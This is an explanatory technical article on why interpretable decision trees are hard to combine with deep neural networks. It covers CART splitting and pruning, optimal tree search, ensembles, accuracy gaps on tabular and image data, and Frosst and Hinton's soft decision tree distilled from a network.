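# Why interpretable decision trees are hard to build into deep networks

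## How a decision tree divides data, and when that makes it readable

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction by applying a short sequence of tests to its input. The outcome of each test determines the next one, and the last test leads to a category in classification or a number in regression. In *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg date the use of such trees to the 1960s. They credit the foundations of the modern field to work from the 1980s on two algorithms: CART, from the book on classification and regression trees by Leo Breiman and colleagues, and ID3, by Ross Quinlan. Both build a tree automatically from labeled examples.

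Unlike a tree, a deep neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. On images, text and other raw data it usually predicts better than a tree, but it is an opaque model, meaning that a person cannot follow its predictions from its parameters. That is a serious defect in finance or medicine, where a prediction often needs a justification, so researchers have tried to combine the tree's legibility with the network's accuracy in one model. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) traces this work back three decades. The difficulty starts with the trees, which are readable only under certain conditions. Most ways of making a tree stronger, or of training it together with a network, violate at least one of those conditions.

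### A tree with three questions

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a small example from a simulated dataset, in which a bank decides whether to grant a customer credit. The tree uses three features, or measured properties of the input: loan status (1 if the customer already has a personal loan with the bank, 0 if not), account balance and age. The first test is whether the customer has a loan. If so, the bank refuses credit. If not, the second test is the account balance, and the bank refuses if it is below 10,354.5. The third test is age, and the bank approves the remaining customers who are older than 26.5 and refuses the rest.

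Each point in this diagram that holds a test or an answer is a node. The first node is the root. An inner node holds a test, called a split, which sends the customer to one of two child nodes. A leaf is a node that holds an answer. The credit tree has three splits and four leaves. A path is the sequence of nodes from the root to a leaf. For a customer of 30 with no loan and a balance of 12,000, the path goes through all three splits to the leaf marked "approve." This path also explains the decision, because it shows that the customer has no loan, has enough money and is old enough. There is no need for a separate explanation afterward, which might not be faithful to how the tree decided.

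The same tree has a geometric form. Treat each customer as a point in a space with three axes, one for loan status, one for balance and one for age. The first split is then a flat cut at right angles to the loan axis. The second cuts the no-loan side at a balance of 10,354.5, and the third cuts what remains above that balance at age 26.5. The result is four boxes that fill the space without overlapping, one for each leaf, and only one of them carries the answer "approve." In symbols, if R₁ to R₄ are the boxes and λ₁ to λ₄ their answers, the prediction for a customer x is

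t(x) = Σ λₗ · 1[x ∈ Rₗ],

where the bracket equals 1 for the box that contains x and 0 for the other three. To learn a tree is to choose the cuts and the answers.

### Dividing until something simple is enough

A constant answer in each box works if the box contains only one kind of case. Some trees use a richer model in each leaf, such as a linear model, which predicts from a weighted sum of the features. For classification, two classes are linearly separable if a single straight boundary can divide them without error. The boundary is a line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, with more.

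Many simple arrangements fail this test. For example, if one class lies near the bottom-left and top-right corners of a square and the other lies near the remaining two corners, no straight line separates them. But after a vertical split down the middle, each half has one class at the bottom and the other at the top, so a horizontal line separates them. *Adaptive Neural Trees* (Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) describes tree learning in general as splitting the input space until linear models are good enough in each part.

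A tree needs fewer splits when its leaves can compute more complex functions. The four-corner problem takes three splits with constant leaves and one with linear leaves. It takes none if the leaf is a large neural network, but then a reader can learn nothing from the tree's structure.

### Three kinds of split on one diagonal boundary

The credit tree uses axis-aligned splits, which compare one feature with a threshold (xᵢ ≥ τ). An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold (w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d ≥ τ). An axis-aligned split is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. A small neural network can also compute the outcome of a split from the whole input.

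How much the choice matters depends on the shape of the true boundary between the classes. Suppose the data has two features, x₁ and x₂, and is spread evenly over the unit square. One class lies above the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and the other below it.

An axis-aligned tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase, as Murthy and colleagues illustrate for a similar case. The tree can cut the square into m vertical strips of width 1/m, then cut each strip horizontally at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle, which makes 2m leaves. The staircase misclassifies two triangles in each strip, each with legs of length 1/(2m) and area 1/(8m²), so the total error is 1/(4m). A tree with 50 leaves (m = 25) therefore gets 1% of cases wrong, and reducing that to 0.1% takes 500 leaves.

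No other arrangement of the cuts does better. Each leaf is a box, and if the diagonal crosses it over a horizontal distance w, the box contains a square of side w that the diagonal cuts in half. Any single answer for the box is therefore wrong on an area of at least w²/2. The distances add up to 1 over all the leaves, and the sum of these minimum errors is smallest when the distances are equal. With L leaves, the total error is therefore at least 1/(2L), which the strips achieve.

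An oblique tree makes no errors with one split, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and two leaves. A neural-network split also needs only two leaves, so it has no advantage over the oblique split on this boundary. But it could follow a curved boundary just as well, which a single oblique split could not.

| Kind of split | Leaves for an error of 1% or less | Numbers stored in the splits | What a person can read off |
|---|---|---|---|
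| Axis-aligned | 50 | 98 (49 splits, each a feature and a threshold) | "x₁ is between 0.44 and 0.48, and x₂ is above 0.46" |
| Oblique | 2 | 3 (two weights and a threshold) | "x₁ is at least as large as x₂" |
| Neural network with eight hidden units | 2 | 33 | No short statement |

The axis-aligned tree is also less readable here. A person could read all fifty leaves and miss the one rule that generates them, even though each path is a true statement in plain terms and, with a balanced layout, needs at most six tests. Utgoff and Brodley (1990) noted in *An Incremental Method for Finding Multivariate Splits for Decision Trees* that simple tests can produce large trees that are hard to understand, and that testing several variables at once can make the tree smaller but the tests themselves hard to understand. Murthy and colleagues warn that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may still contain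 more information overall, because each of its tests is more complicated.

The diagonal example also makes oblique splits look easier to read than they usually are, because "x₁ is at least as large as x₂" is an unusually simple weighted sum. A split with forty features and forty different weights has no such simple reading. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) limits each split to two features, because a person can still inspect a plot of the boundary. *CART-ELC* (2025) calls oblique trees "fairly interpretable" because they are shallower. Marton is more skeptical of their interpretability, especially when many weights are nonzero.

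Some weighted sums are meaningful to the people who use them. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) uses oblique trees to plan bridge maintenance. Bridge engineers already combine the condition of a bridge's parts into a single health index, so a split on a weighted sum resembles a familiar rule of acting when the index crosses a threshold. The arithmetic is the same as in any other oblique split, but these engineers can read it because they are used to working with such an index.

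Oblique splits are also harder to find. For n data points with d features, Murthy and colleagues count n · d distinct axis-aligned splits, few enough to try them all. The number of distinct oblique splits can reach 2ᵈ times the number of ways to choose d points out of n. With 1,000 points and 10 features, that is 10,000 axis-aligned splits against up to roughly 3 × 10²⁶ oblique ones. Exhaustive search is infeasible at that scale, and for splits computed by a neural network, it is unclear how to even list the candidates. The obvious alternative is gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

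### What a network does instead, and why a hard split has no useful gradient

A deep network computes features in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds offsets, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, giving aₗ = φ(Wₗaₗ₋₁ + bₗ), where the weights W and offsets b are parameters. Later layers thus work on features computed by earlier layers rather than on raw pixels or words. In a typical classifier the last layer is linear, so the layers before it have to transform the data until the classes are close to linearly separable. The network reshapes the whole space so that one simple model can separate the classes, whereas a tree divides the space into pieces that are each simple enough for a simple model. Training sets all the network's parameters together by gradient descent. A loss J measures the error on the training examples, and its gradient consists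 of the derivatives ∂J/∂θ, which show how J would change if each parameter θ moved slightly. Each parameter then takes a small step in the direction that reduces J, θ ← θ − η · ∂J/∂θ, where η is the step size, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

Gradient descent can't train a split like those in the credit tree. Suppose no customer in the training data has a balance between 10,300 and 10,400. Any threshold in that range produces the same predictions and the same loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero, and gradient descent leaves the threshold where it is. When the threshold passes a customer's balance, the loss jumps and has no derivative at that point. Gradient descent can't choose the feature either, because there is nothing halfway between testing balance and testing age. If the tree sits on top of a neural network, the lower layers get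 no training signal through the split, because their derivatives are multiplied by the split's zero derivative.

CART avoids the problem by not using gradients. It tries the candidate splits at a node, keeps the best and moves on to the next node. This works for axis-aligned splits on a table of given features, but not for splits that are themselves networks. Tanno and colleagues point out that the lack of a gradient hinders the use of complex splitting functions. Training more powerful splits therefore requires gradients, and getting them requires a way around the hard choice at each node.

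The usual remedy is to soften the routing. Hard routing sends each input down exactly one branch at every split, while soft routing sends it down both, with probabilities that sum to one and change smoothly with the parameters (typically through an S-shaped function of a weighted sum). Multiplying the branch probabilities from the root to a leaf gives that leaf's path probability. The tree's prediction is the average of all the leaves' predictions, weighted by path probability. Some newer methods keep the hard choice and use a smooth function's gradient during training.

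Softening makes a tree harder to read correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soft version of the credit tree gives one applicant a probability of 0.9 for the no-loan branch, 0.6 for the high-balance branch and 0.7 for the older branch. These branches lead to a leaf that approves the credit, with a path probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. The other three leaves all refuse, with path probabilities of 0.1, 0.36 and 0.162, which add up to 0.622. The full weighted prediction is therefore "refuse," even though a person who follows the likeliest branch at every split would read "approve."

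### Four conditions for reading a tree

A person can read a tree's prediction when a single path leads to it, each split has a meaning that a person can state, the tree is small, and the leaf gives a definite answer. Writers on interpretability have proposed different combinations of these conditions. Wan and colleagues, for example, want discrete decisions in sequence, "pure" leaves that each stand for a single class, and no ensembles (groups of trees that vote).

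The softened credit tree does not meet the first condition because its answer comes from all four leaves. An ensemble does not meet it either, even if each tree is clear, because the reader has to follow one path in every tree and then add up the votes.

Of the conditions for readability, meaningful inputs are the hardest to achieve in deep learning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation, and gives the example of a tree node that selects patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Such an explanation is possible only if the inputs mean something. A split on whether the 412th pixel is brighter than 0.3 is axis-aligned and easy to state, but it tells a person almost nothing about the picture. A split on a feature from the tenth layer of a network may be far more useful for telling cats from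 dogs, but the feature has no name. A tree built on images may therefore be unreadable even though it has the same form as a readable tree built on a bank's records.

Lipton distinguishes between understanding a whole model and retracing its calculation for one input. A tree's number of nodes affects how hard it is to understand as a whole, and it can grow much faster than the length of a path, which determines how many tests a person must retrace. The staircase tree for the diagonal has 99 nodes but at most six tests on any path. A bank clerk who must explain one refusal only has to follow one path, but an auditor who wants to know what the tree does in general has to understand the whole tree. Lipton concludes that trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

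The last condition is that a person can understand the leaf at the end of the path. A leaf labelled "refuse" gives a definite answer. A leaf where 55% of the training customers repaid is less definite, though a person can still read it as a rate. If the leaf contains another opaque network, the path explains only how the input reached that leaf.

### Whether a person can tell when the model is wrong

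All four conditions describe the model, but interpretability can also be defined by what people can do with it. Wan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can check its prediction and determine when it has made a sizable mistake. They take this definition from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which treats detecting mistakes as one of several outcomes worth measuring, along with how well people can predict the model's output and how far they follow it when they should.

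Their experiments suggest that seeing how a model works does not necessarily help people use it. Across four studies, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two features and others one with eight; some saw the coefficients and others only the output. The model's prediction for each apartment was the same in every condition, so only the presentation differed. Participants who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients shown were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped them. In the first study, two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who could not.

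The likely reason is information overload. When the researchers added a note pointing out the odd apartments, the difference essentially disappeared. In another study, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with the clear model corrected its errors better than in the earlier studies. These studies tested laypeople using linear models, so the result does not transfer directly to trees. But a tree with visible splits also shows people more information, and whether this helps them catch errors needs to be tested.

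Explanations added to an opaque model after training can also do harm. In the second experiment of *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), people guessed which wrong label an image classifier had given. They were right 73% of the time without visual explanations and 63% with them. The explanations significantly lowered accuracy on mistakes that one would particularly want an explanation to expose, where the classifier had confused similar-looking objects or relied on the background. For example, it labeled a bathroom scene "shower curtain" when there was no curtain in it.

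No agreed definition of interpretability settles which of these tests should count. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the term had no formal technical meaning, and both Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and Wan and colleagues later acknowledged the lack of consensus. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent, objective way to rank different kinds of model by interpretability. It used structural measures instead, which for trees means size. That is practical for an experiment with more than 700,000 training runs, too many for people to judge. But a node count gives two fifteen-node trees the same score even if one tests blood pressure and the other tests a weighted sum of four hundred pixels.

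## Single decision trees and what they cost in accuracy

CART is still the standard way to grow a decision tree from data. It is fast because it never revisits a split, but for the same reason its trees are often larger or less accurate than they need to be. A better search can recover some of the lost accuracy. The rest is lost because a few tests on single features cannot express everything that hundreds of trees or a neural network can.

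### How CART grows a tree

For classification, CART measures how mixed the classes are at each node with the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p_c², where p_c is the share of the node's training cases that belong to class c. This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the node, with replacement, have different classes. A node with a single class scores 0, and an even mix of two classes scores 0.5. The gain of a split is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of its two children, weighted by their numbers of cases. CART computes the gain for every feature and every threshold between neighboring values, keeps the split with the largest gain, and repeats this on each child.

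Marton works through an example with 20 invented Titanic passengers, 7 of whom survived. The features are age and whether the fare was low or high. The impurity at the root is 1 − 0.35² − 0.65² = 0.455. A split at age 18.5 puts 4 passengers on the younger side, 3 of them survivors, and 16 on the older side, 4 of them survivors. Both children happen to have an impurity of 0.375, so the gain is

0.455 − (4/20 · 0.375 + 16/20 · 0.375) = 0.080.

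The next best split, at age 56, gains 0.046, and the fare gains less than 0.001. CART therefore starts with age 18.5.

A greedy search would often get stuck if it chose splits by counting errors. Predicting "died" for all 20 passengers makes 7 errors. After a split at age 56, "died" is still the majority answer on both sides, so there are still 7 errors and the split appears useless. But it isolates a group of seven passengers with only one survivor, which lowers the Gini impurity. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared such measures on 109 datasets. Greedy trees predicted new cases significantly better with Gini impurity and similar measures than with error counts, but the opposite was true for trees found by exhaustive search.

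CART stops at a node when all its cases have the same class or no split can separate them. Users often add a maximum depth or a minimum number of cases per leaf. Without such limits, the tree fits noise in the training data, but stopping early is also risky, because a split with almost no gain can make a very good split possible below it. CART therefore grows a large tree and then prunes it. Pruning looks for the subtree that minimizes R(T) + α|T|, where R(T) is the training error, |T| is the number of leaves and α is the penalty per leaf. Starting from the full tree, the algorithm repeatedly removes the branch whose removal adds the least error per leaf removed, until only the root remains. It then uses held-out data to choose which tree in this series to keep.

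### What a greedy search misses

With a depth limit of three, CART classifies 17 of Marton's 20 passengers correctly. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines whole trees, found a tree that splits on fare first and classifies 19 correctly. Moving one of that tree's thresholds from 29.5 to 38.5 years would make it classify all 20 correctly. CART can't find such a tree because fare is almost useless as a first split and only helps in combination with age. Marton designed the data to expose this weakness and scored the trees on their training data, so the example doesn't measure accuracy on new passengers.

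The extreme case is the exclusive-or pattern, the earlier example with each class in two opposite corners of a square. Spread points evenly over the unit square, and let a point belong to class 1 if exactly one of its two features exceeds 0.5. Every vertical line through the square runs half through one class and half through the other, so any vertical split leaves equal shares of the two classes on both sides. Both children then have the parent's impurity of 0.5, and the gain is zero. The same holds for horizontal splits. A tree with three splits and four leaves can classify every point correctly, but its first split must be down the middle, and CART scores that split no higher than any other.

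In a finite sample, chance makes some gains slightly positive, and CART chooses the split with the largest gain. Suppose that split is on x₁ at 0.1. The narrow strip on the left then needs only one more split. In the remaining part, the classes are no longer balanced within the top and bottom halves (the shares are 4/9 and 5/9), so a split on x₂ at 0.5 has a small gain of 0.006, and two more splits on x₁ then separate the classes. The tree has six leaves instead of four, which is a small increase. But if each path were limited to two tests, the tree would be right only 60% of the time, while the best tree of that depth makes no errors.

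Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that, for any depth limit, there are datasets on which a greedy tree does barely better than random guessing while their own method, which looks several splits ahead, is almost perfectly accurate.

### Searching for the best tree

The obvious remedy is to compare whole trees. With 20 yes-or-no features, a greedy search for a tree of depth 4 considers at most 20 splits at each of 15 nodes, or 300 in all, but there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*). Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding an optimal tree is NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that always does it in polynomial time, and such a method would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems.

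Solvers for optimal trees get around much of the work because, once the first split is fixed, the best left subtree does not depend on the right one. Let E(D, d) be the smallest number of errors that a tree of depth d can make on the data D. Then

E(D, d) = min over all splits of [E(D_left, d − 1) + E(D_right, d − 1)],

and E(D, 0) is the number of cases outside the majority class. The solver stores each result and reuses it when a different sequence of splits leads to the same subset of the data. It also skips splits that cannot beat the best tree so far. Suppose the best tree with a certain threshold at the root makes 40 errors, and the solver already has a tree with 30. Moving the threshold past k training cases can remove at most k errors, so no threshold within ten cases of the current one is worth trying.

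Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University developed one line of solvers. GOSDT, from 2020, minimizes errors plus a penalty for each leaf. Its 2025 successor, SPLIT, searches all combinations of splits near the root but chooses greedily near the leaves, where Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices make the tree only slightly worse. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. PRAXIS, from 2026, approximates the whole set of trees whose scores are close to the best.

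These three methods need yes-or-no features, so numbers such as age must first be cut into ranges. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) reports that exact search on the raw numbers is practical only to a depth of 3 or 4. If the solver runs out of time, the result can be much worse than a greedy tree. With a ten-minute limit and a depth of 6, the exact solver ConTree reached 58.2% accuracy on a dataset of beans, against 89.7% for C4.5, Quinlan's greedy successor to ID3. ConTree optimizes the left side of the tree before the right, so an interrupted search leaves a lopsided tree. The paper's own method starts from the greedy tree and searches progressively further from it, which gave 90.8%. At depth 5, its trees beat C4.5 on 13 of 16 datasets and were 1.3 percentage points more accurate on average across all 16.

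Methods for building regression trees, which predict numbers, are also improving quickly. In *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, Van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026) tested 18 search strategies within one framework. The best was more than ten times faster on regression than the previous state of the art.

Optimal search improves accuracy only modestly. In the 2024 comparison by van der Linden and colleagues, optimal trees beat CART by 1.3 points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. CART without a depth limit was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times as large. The benefit of optimal search is therefore mainly a smaller tree for the same accuracy, which matters a good deal if someone has to read it. The study also found that the gap in size or accuracy grew with more data, and that properly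 tuned optimal trees overfitted less than greedy ones. These results contradict two common objections to optimal trees, that greedy search catches up with more data and that exhaustive search overfits.

### Hundreds of trees instead of one

Most people who want accuracy from trees use many of them. A random forest trains each tree on its own random sample of the data, considers a random selection of features at each split, and combines the trees' predictions by voting. This helps because single trees are unstable. Changing a few training cases can change the first split and everything below it, and combining many trees cancels much of that variation. Boosting, the method behind the XGBoost library, adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

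On the sonar dataset, where a model has to tell metal cylinders from rocks by their echoes, ensembles of trees were more accurate than a single tree but much larger. In *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023) trained a single tree with about 14 splits that was 73.5% accurate. XGBoost reached 85.5% with about 300 splits, and a random forest reached 82.6% with about 2,000.

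No single path explains an ensemble's prediction. In a boosted ensemble, even one leaf is hard to interpret, because it holds a small correction to the sum of all earlier trees rather than its own prediction. A person could check each of the 300 splits and still not know why the model classified an echo as a rock.

### How large the gap is on tabular data

In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared readable trees with a boosted ensemble on 21 two-class datasets. They limited single trees to a depth of 4 and allowed each method up to an hour of tuning on each division of the data. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

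| Model | Mean balanced accuracy | Mean number of leaves | Mean tests per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.790 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| CART | 0.822 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Gradient-trained tree with up to four branches per split | 0.832 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| XGBoost | 0.865 | Many trees | One path in every tree |

A single CART tree scores 4.3 points below XGBoost on average. Surprisingly, SPLIT does worse than CART even though it searches more thoroughly. Three datasets account for almost 90% of the difference, and on each of them SPLIT scores between 0.51 and 0.61, close to the score for always predicting the same class. This is probably because SPLIT minimizes the total number of errors, which rewards ignoring a rare class, while the benchmark weights both classes equally. The result reflects this mismatch more than the value of a thorough search. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend training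 an optimal tree on the same measure used to evaluate it.

The gap between CART and XGBoost varied widely across the 21 datasets. On 10 of them, CART came within two points of XGBoost or beat it. On the other 11, it trailed by 3 to 19 points. The largest gap was on electricity prices, where CART scored 0.727 and XGBoost scored 0.912.

On the nine small datasets that Good and colleagues used, a single tree averaged 88.6% accuracy, XGBoost 93.0% and a small neural network 93.6%. Boosted trees are no longer clearly the state of the art for tabular data, although larger benchmarks long favored them and Marton still describes them that way. On *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 datasets that Erickson and colleagues published in 2025, deep networks matched boosted trees when given enough computing time and combined into ensembles, and pretrained models did best on smaller datasets.

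The best-known pretrained model is TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables to predict a missing column. It takes a new training table as input and makes predictions without further training, but it is no easier to read than any other deep network. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. The gap between a readable tree and the best opaque model on small tables is therefore probably larger than the 4.3 points between CART and XGBoost.

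### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Rudin argues that a model does not have to be opaque to be accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, she writes, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones once the data is properly prepared. Her main example is the prediction of rearrest in Florida, where three short rules about age, sex and earlier offenses were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. She adds that a readable model lets analysts notice and fix faults in the data, which can raise accuracy. An explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it.

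She also argues that if a dataset allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, known as the Rashomon set, at least one of them is likely to be simple. PRAXIS makes this idea usable for trees by letting an expert look through the near-optimal trees and choose one that is fair or agrees with medical knowledge. But Heile and colleagues define near-optimal relative to the best tree of limited depth, so even a large set of near-optimal trees may not include one that matches XGBoost.

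On about half of the datasets in the benchmark by Park and colleagues, the results support Rudin's claim that interpretable models are often as accurate as complex ones. On the other half, a tree of depth 4 is clearly less accurate. This does not refute her claim, because she also counts other models as interpretable, such as short scoring systems and sparse linear models. In the experiments by Good and colleagues, logistic regression, a linear model, was the most accurate of the standard methods on heart disease at 82.2%, ahead of XGBoost and the neural network at 79.2% each and a single tree at 70.7%. Anyone who tried only a tree on those data would have wrongly concluded that an interpretable model had to be much less accurate.

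A more serious weakness is that the data must be well prepared. Good and colleagues point out that trees often depend on features that experts crafted by hand. Some of the system's intelligence then comes from this preparation, which a comparison on already prepared data doesn't measure.

Others dispute that interpretability should come first. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons, and that doctors should care more about whether a system's accuracy has been carefully verified than about whether they can explain it. Rudin would answer that verification is harder when nobody can see what the model relies on. How much weight each side deserves depends on the size of the accuracy gap, which is under two points on some datasets and almost nineteen on another.

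### Why the argument stops at images

Rudin has good reason to limit her claim to structured data, where each column has a fixed meaning. If the third column of a bank's table is the customer's age, it is the age in every row. The same pixel position in different photographs can show an eye, a wall or the sky, depending on where the camera pointed.

A handwritten "1" in an image of 28 by 28 pixels might have a vertical stroke that covers columns 13 and 14. A tree's first split may test whether the pixel in row 14, column 14 is dark. If the picture moves three pixels to the right, the stroke covers columns 16 and 17. That pixel is no longer dark, so the image goes down the other branch, even though a person would still read it as a "1."

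The tree could learn to handle shifts, but it would have to be very large. To establish that a row of 28 pixels contains no stroke two pixels wide, it has to test at least 14 of them, one from each neighboring pair, and that covers only one row and one simple shape. It then has to repeat any later test, such as one for the horizontal bar that would make the digit a "7," in a separate subtree for each position of the stroke. Each subtree needs its own training examples, and a tree this large is hard for a person to read.

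CART also does not use information about which pixels are neighbors. If someone scrambled the pixels of all training and test images in the same way, people could no longer recognize the digits, but CART would grow an equally accurate tree, apart from differences caused by how it breaks ties.

A convolutional network, the classic kind of deep network for images, applies the same small set of weights at every place in the picture. A detector for vertical strokes therefore responds to a stroke wherever it is, and later layers can combine the responses without depending much on exact position. Ensembles of ordinary trees do not close the accuracy gap. Tanno and colleagues report far higher errors for a random forest than for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs. On images, a tree needs better features to make useful splits, and the most successful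 way to get them is to train a network.

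## A soft decision tree trained to copy a neural network

A trained network can improve a tree without becoming part of it. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a network on labeled data and then trained a tree to reproduce its outputs, a technique called distillation. The finished tree makes predictions without the network. Frosst and Hinton expected it to be somewhat less accurate than the network, but they wanted a model whose every prediction a person could explain. The tree still takes raw pixels as input, but each split uses a weighted sum of all the pixels, and soft routing allows the tree to be trained by gradient descent.

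### From experts to fixed leaves

Soft trees date from the early 1990s. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993; journal version 1994) described a tree with a linear model, or "expert," in each leaf. Each inner node holds a gating network, which uses the input to compute a weight for each branch. The prediction is the weighted average of all the experts' outputs.

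They used soft splits to get steadier estimates. The slope of a line fitted to data depends most on the points at the far ends, and a hard split prevents each region from using distant points that would steady its estimate. With a soft split, data from neighboring regions still counts. The gate's weights determine how soft the split is. Large weights make a sharp boundary, while zero weights give every expert the same fixed share everywhere.

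Jordan and Jacobs trained the tree with the expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between dividing credit for each example among the experts and refitting the experts and gates using those shares. If a gate gives two experts equal weight, and they assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct answer, the first expert gets 80% of the credit.

Frosst and Hinton replaced the expert at each leaf with a fixed probability distribution over the classes. They called the result a "hierarchical mixture of bigots" because each leaf gives the same answer whatever the input. A leaf is therefore easy to read (90% "3" and 10% "8," for example), and only the splits depend on the input. Adaptive neural trees later generalized the design by allowing neural networks in the splits, in the leaves and on the edges between nodes.

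### One prediction in numbers

At each inner node, the soft tree computes the probability of taking the right branch:

p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The vector w holds one weight per pixel, b is an offset, and σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. The factor β is the inverse temperature, and raising it pushes the probabilities at every split closer to 0 or 1.

An invented tree of depth 2 distinguishes threes from eights by the darkness of two areas of the image. In this example, the darkness values are 0.8 and 0.3, and β = 1. The root computes 4(0.8) − 2(0.3) − 1 = 1.6, so it sends the image right with probability σ(1.6) = 0.832. The weighted sum is 0.4 at the left child and 0.3 at the right child, so their right branches have probabilities 0.599 and 0.574. Multiplying the branch probabilities along each path gives the four path probabilities.

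| Leaf | Path probability | Leaf's probability of "3" | Contribution to the loss if the image is a "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.067 | 0.9 | 0.007 |
| Left, right | 0.101 | 0.3 | 0.121 |
| Right, left | 0.354 | 0.1 | 0.815 |
| Right, right | 0.478 | 0.8 | 0.107 |

The tree can answer from the leaf with the largest path probability, which gives "3" a probability of 0.80, or it can average all four leaves, which gives it 0.51. Both methods choose "3", but a person who reads only the most likely leaf will see far more certainty than the whole tree supports. With β = 5, that leaf's path probability rises to 0.817 and the averaged probability of "3" rises to 0.67, which is closer to the leaf's 0.80.

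For training, Frosst and Hinton measure how badly each leaf predicts the target and weight the result by the leaf's path probability:

L(x) = −Σₗ Pₗ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₗₖ.

Here Pₗ is the path probability of leaf ℓ, Qₗₖ is the probability that leaf gives to class k, and Tₖ is the target for that class. The formula printed in the paper contains an extra logarithm of a negative number, so this version follows the paper's description in words. The example's loss is 1.050, mostly from the leaf that favors "8." Unlike CART, the method fixes the size of the tree in advance and adjusts all the splits and leaves together.

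### Why confident splits stop learning

Let a = x·w + b be the weighted sum at one split, and let P be the probability that the input reaches that split. With β = 1, the derivative of the loss is

∂L/∂a = P · p(1 − p) · (L_right − L_left),

where L_right and L_left are the average losses below the two branches. At the right child in the example, P is 0.832, p is 0.574, and the losses are 0.223 and 2.303. The derivative is −0.42, so gradient descent raises a and sends more of the image to the leaf that favors "3."

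The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. Even if the same split sent 99% of the image to the wrong leaf, the derivative would be only −0.017, about 25 times smaller. A split that becomes confident too early therefore hardly learns anything more.

Frosst and Hinton's loss contributes to the problem. Jordan and Jacobs instead maximize the probability that the blended prediction gives to the correct answer, which corrects a confident gate more strongly when it is badly wrong. Suppose a gate puts 99% of the weight on an expert that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001, while the other expert gives it 0.9. The derivative at the gate has magnitude 0.89 under Jordan and Jacobs's loss and 0.067 under Frosst and Hinton's. But Frosst and Hinton's loss trains each leaf to be right on its own, which suits a tree that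 will answer from a single leaf.

Frosst and Hinton found that training tended to get stuck with some splits sending almost everything to one side. They therefore added a penalty for unequal use of the branches. For each split, let α be the average probability of going right, with each input weighted by its probability of reaching the split. The penalty is

C = −λ Σ [0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α)],

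summed over all splits, with λ setting its strength. It is smallest at α = 0.5. If a split sends every input right with probability 0.99, the slope of the penalty with respect to a shared shift in a is λ(0.99 − 0.5) = 0.49λ. The penalty therefore still pulls the split back where the sigmoid has almost silenced the ordinary training signal. It doesn't rule out confident decisions about individual images, because a split that sends half of them right with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.01 still has α = 0.5.

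Equal use makes sense near the root, but a split near the leaves may have to separate two classes of very different sizes. Frosst and Hinton therefore made the penalty proportional to 2⁻ᵈ at depth d. A deep split also sees few examples in each training batch, which makes its α a noisy estimate, so they averaged α over recent batches, using a longer period for deeper splits. Together, these changes gave much better test accuracy.

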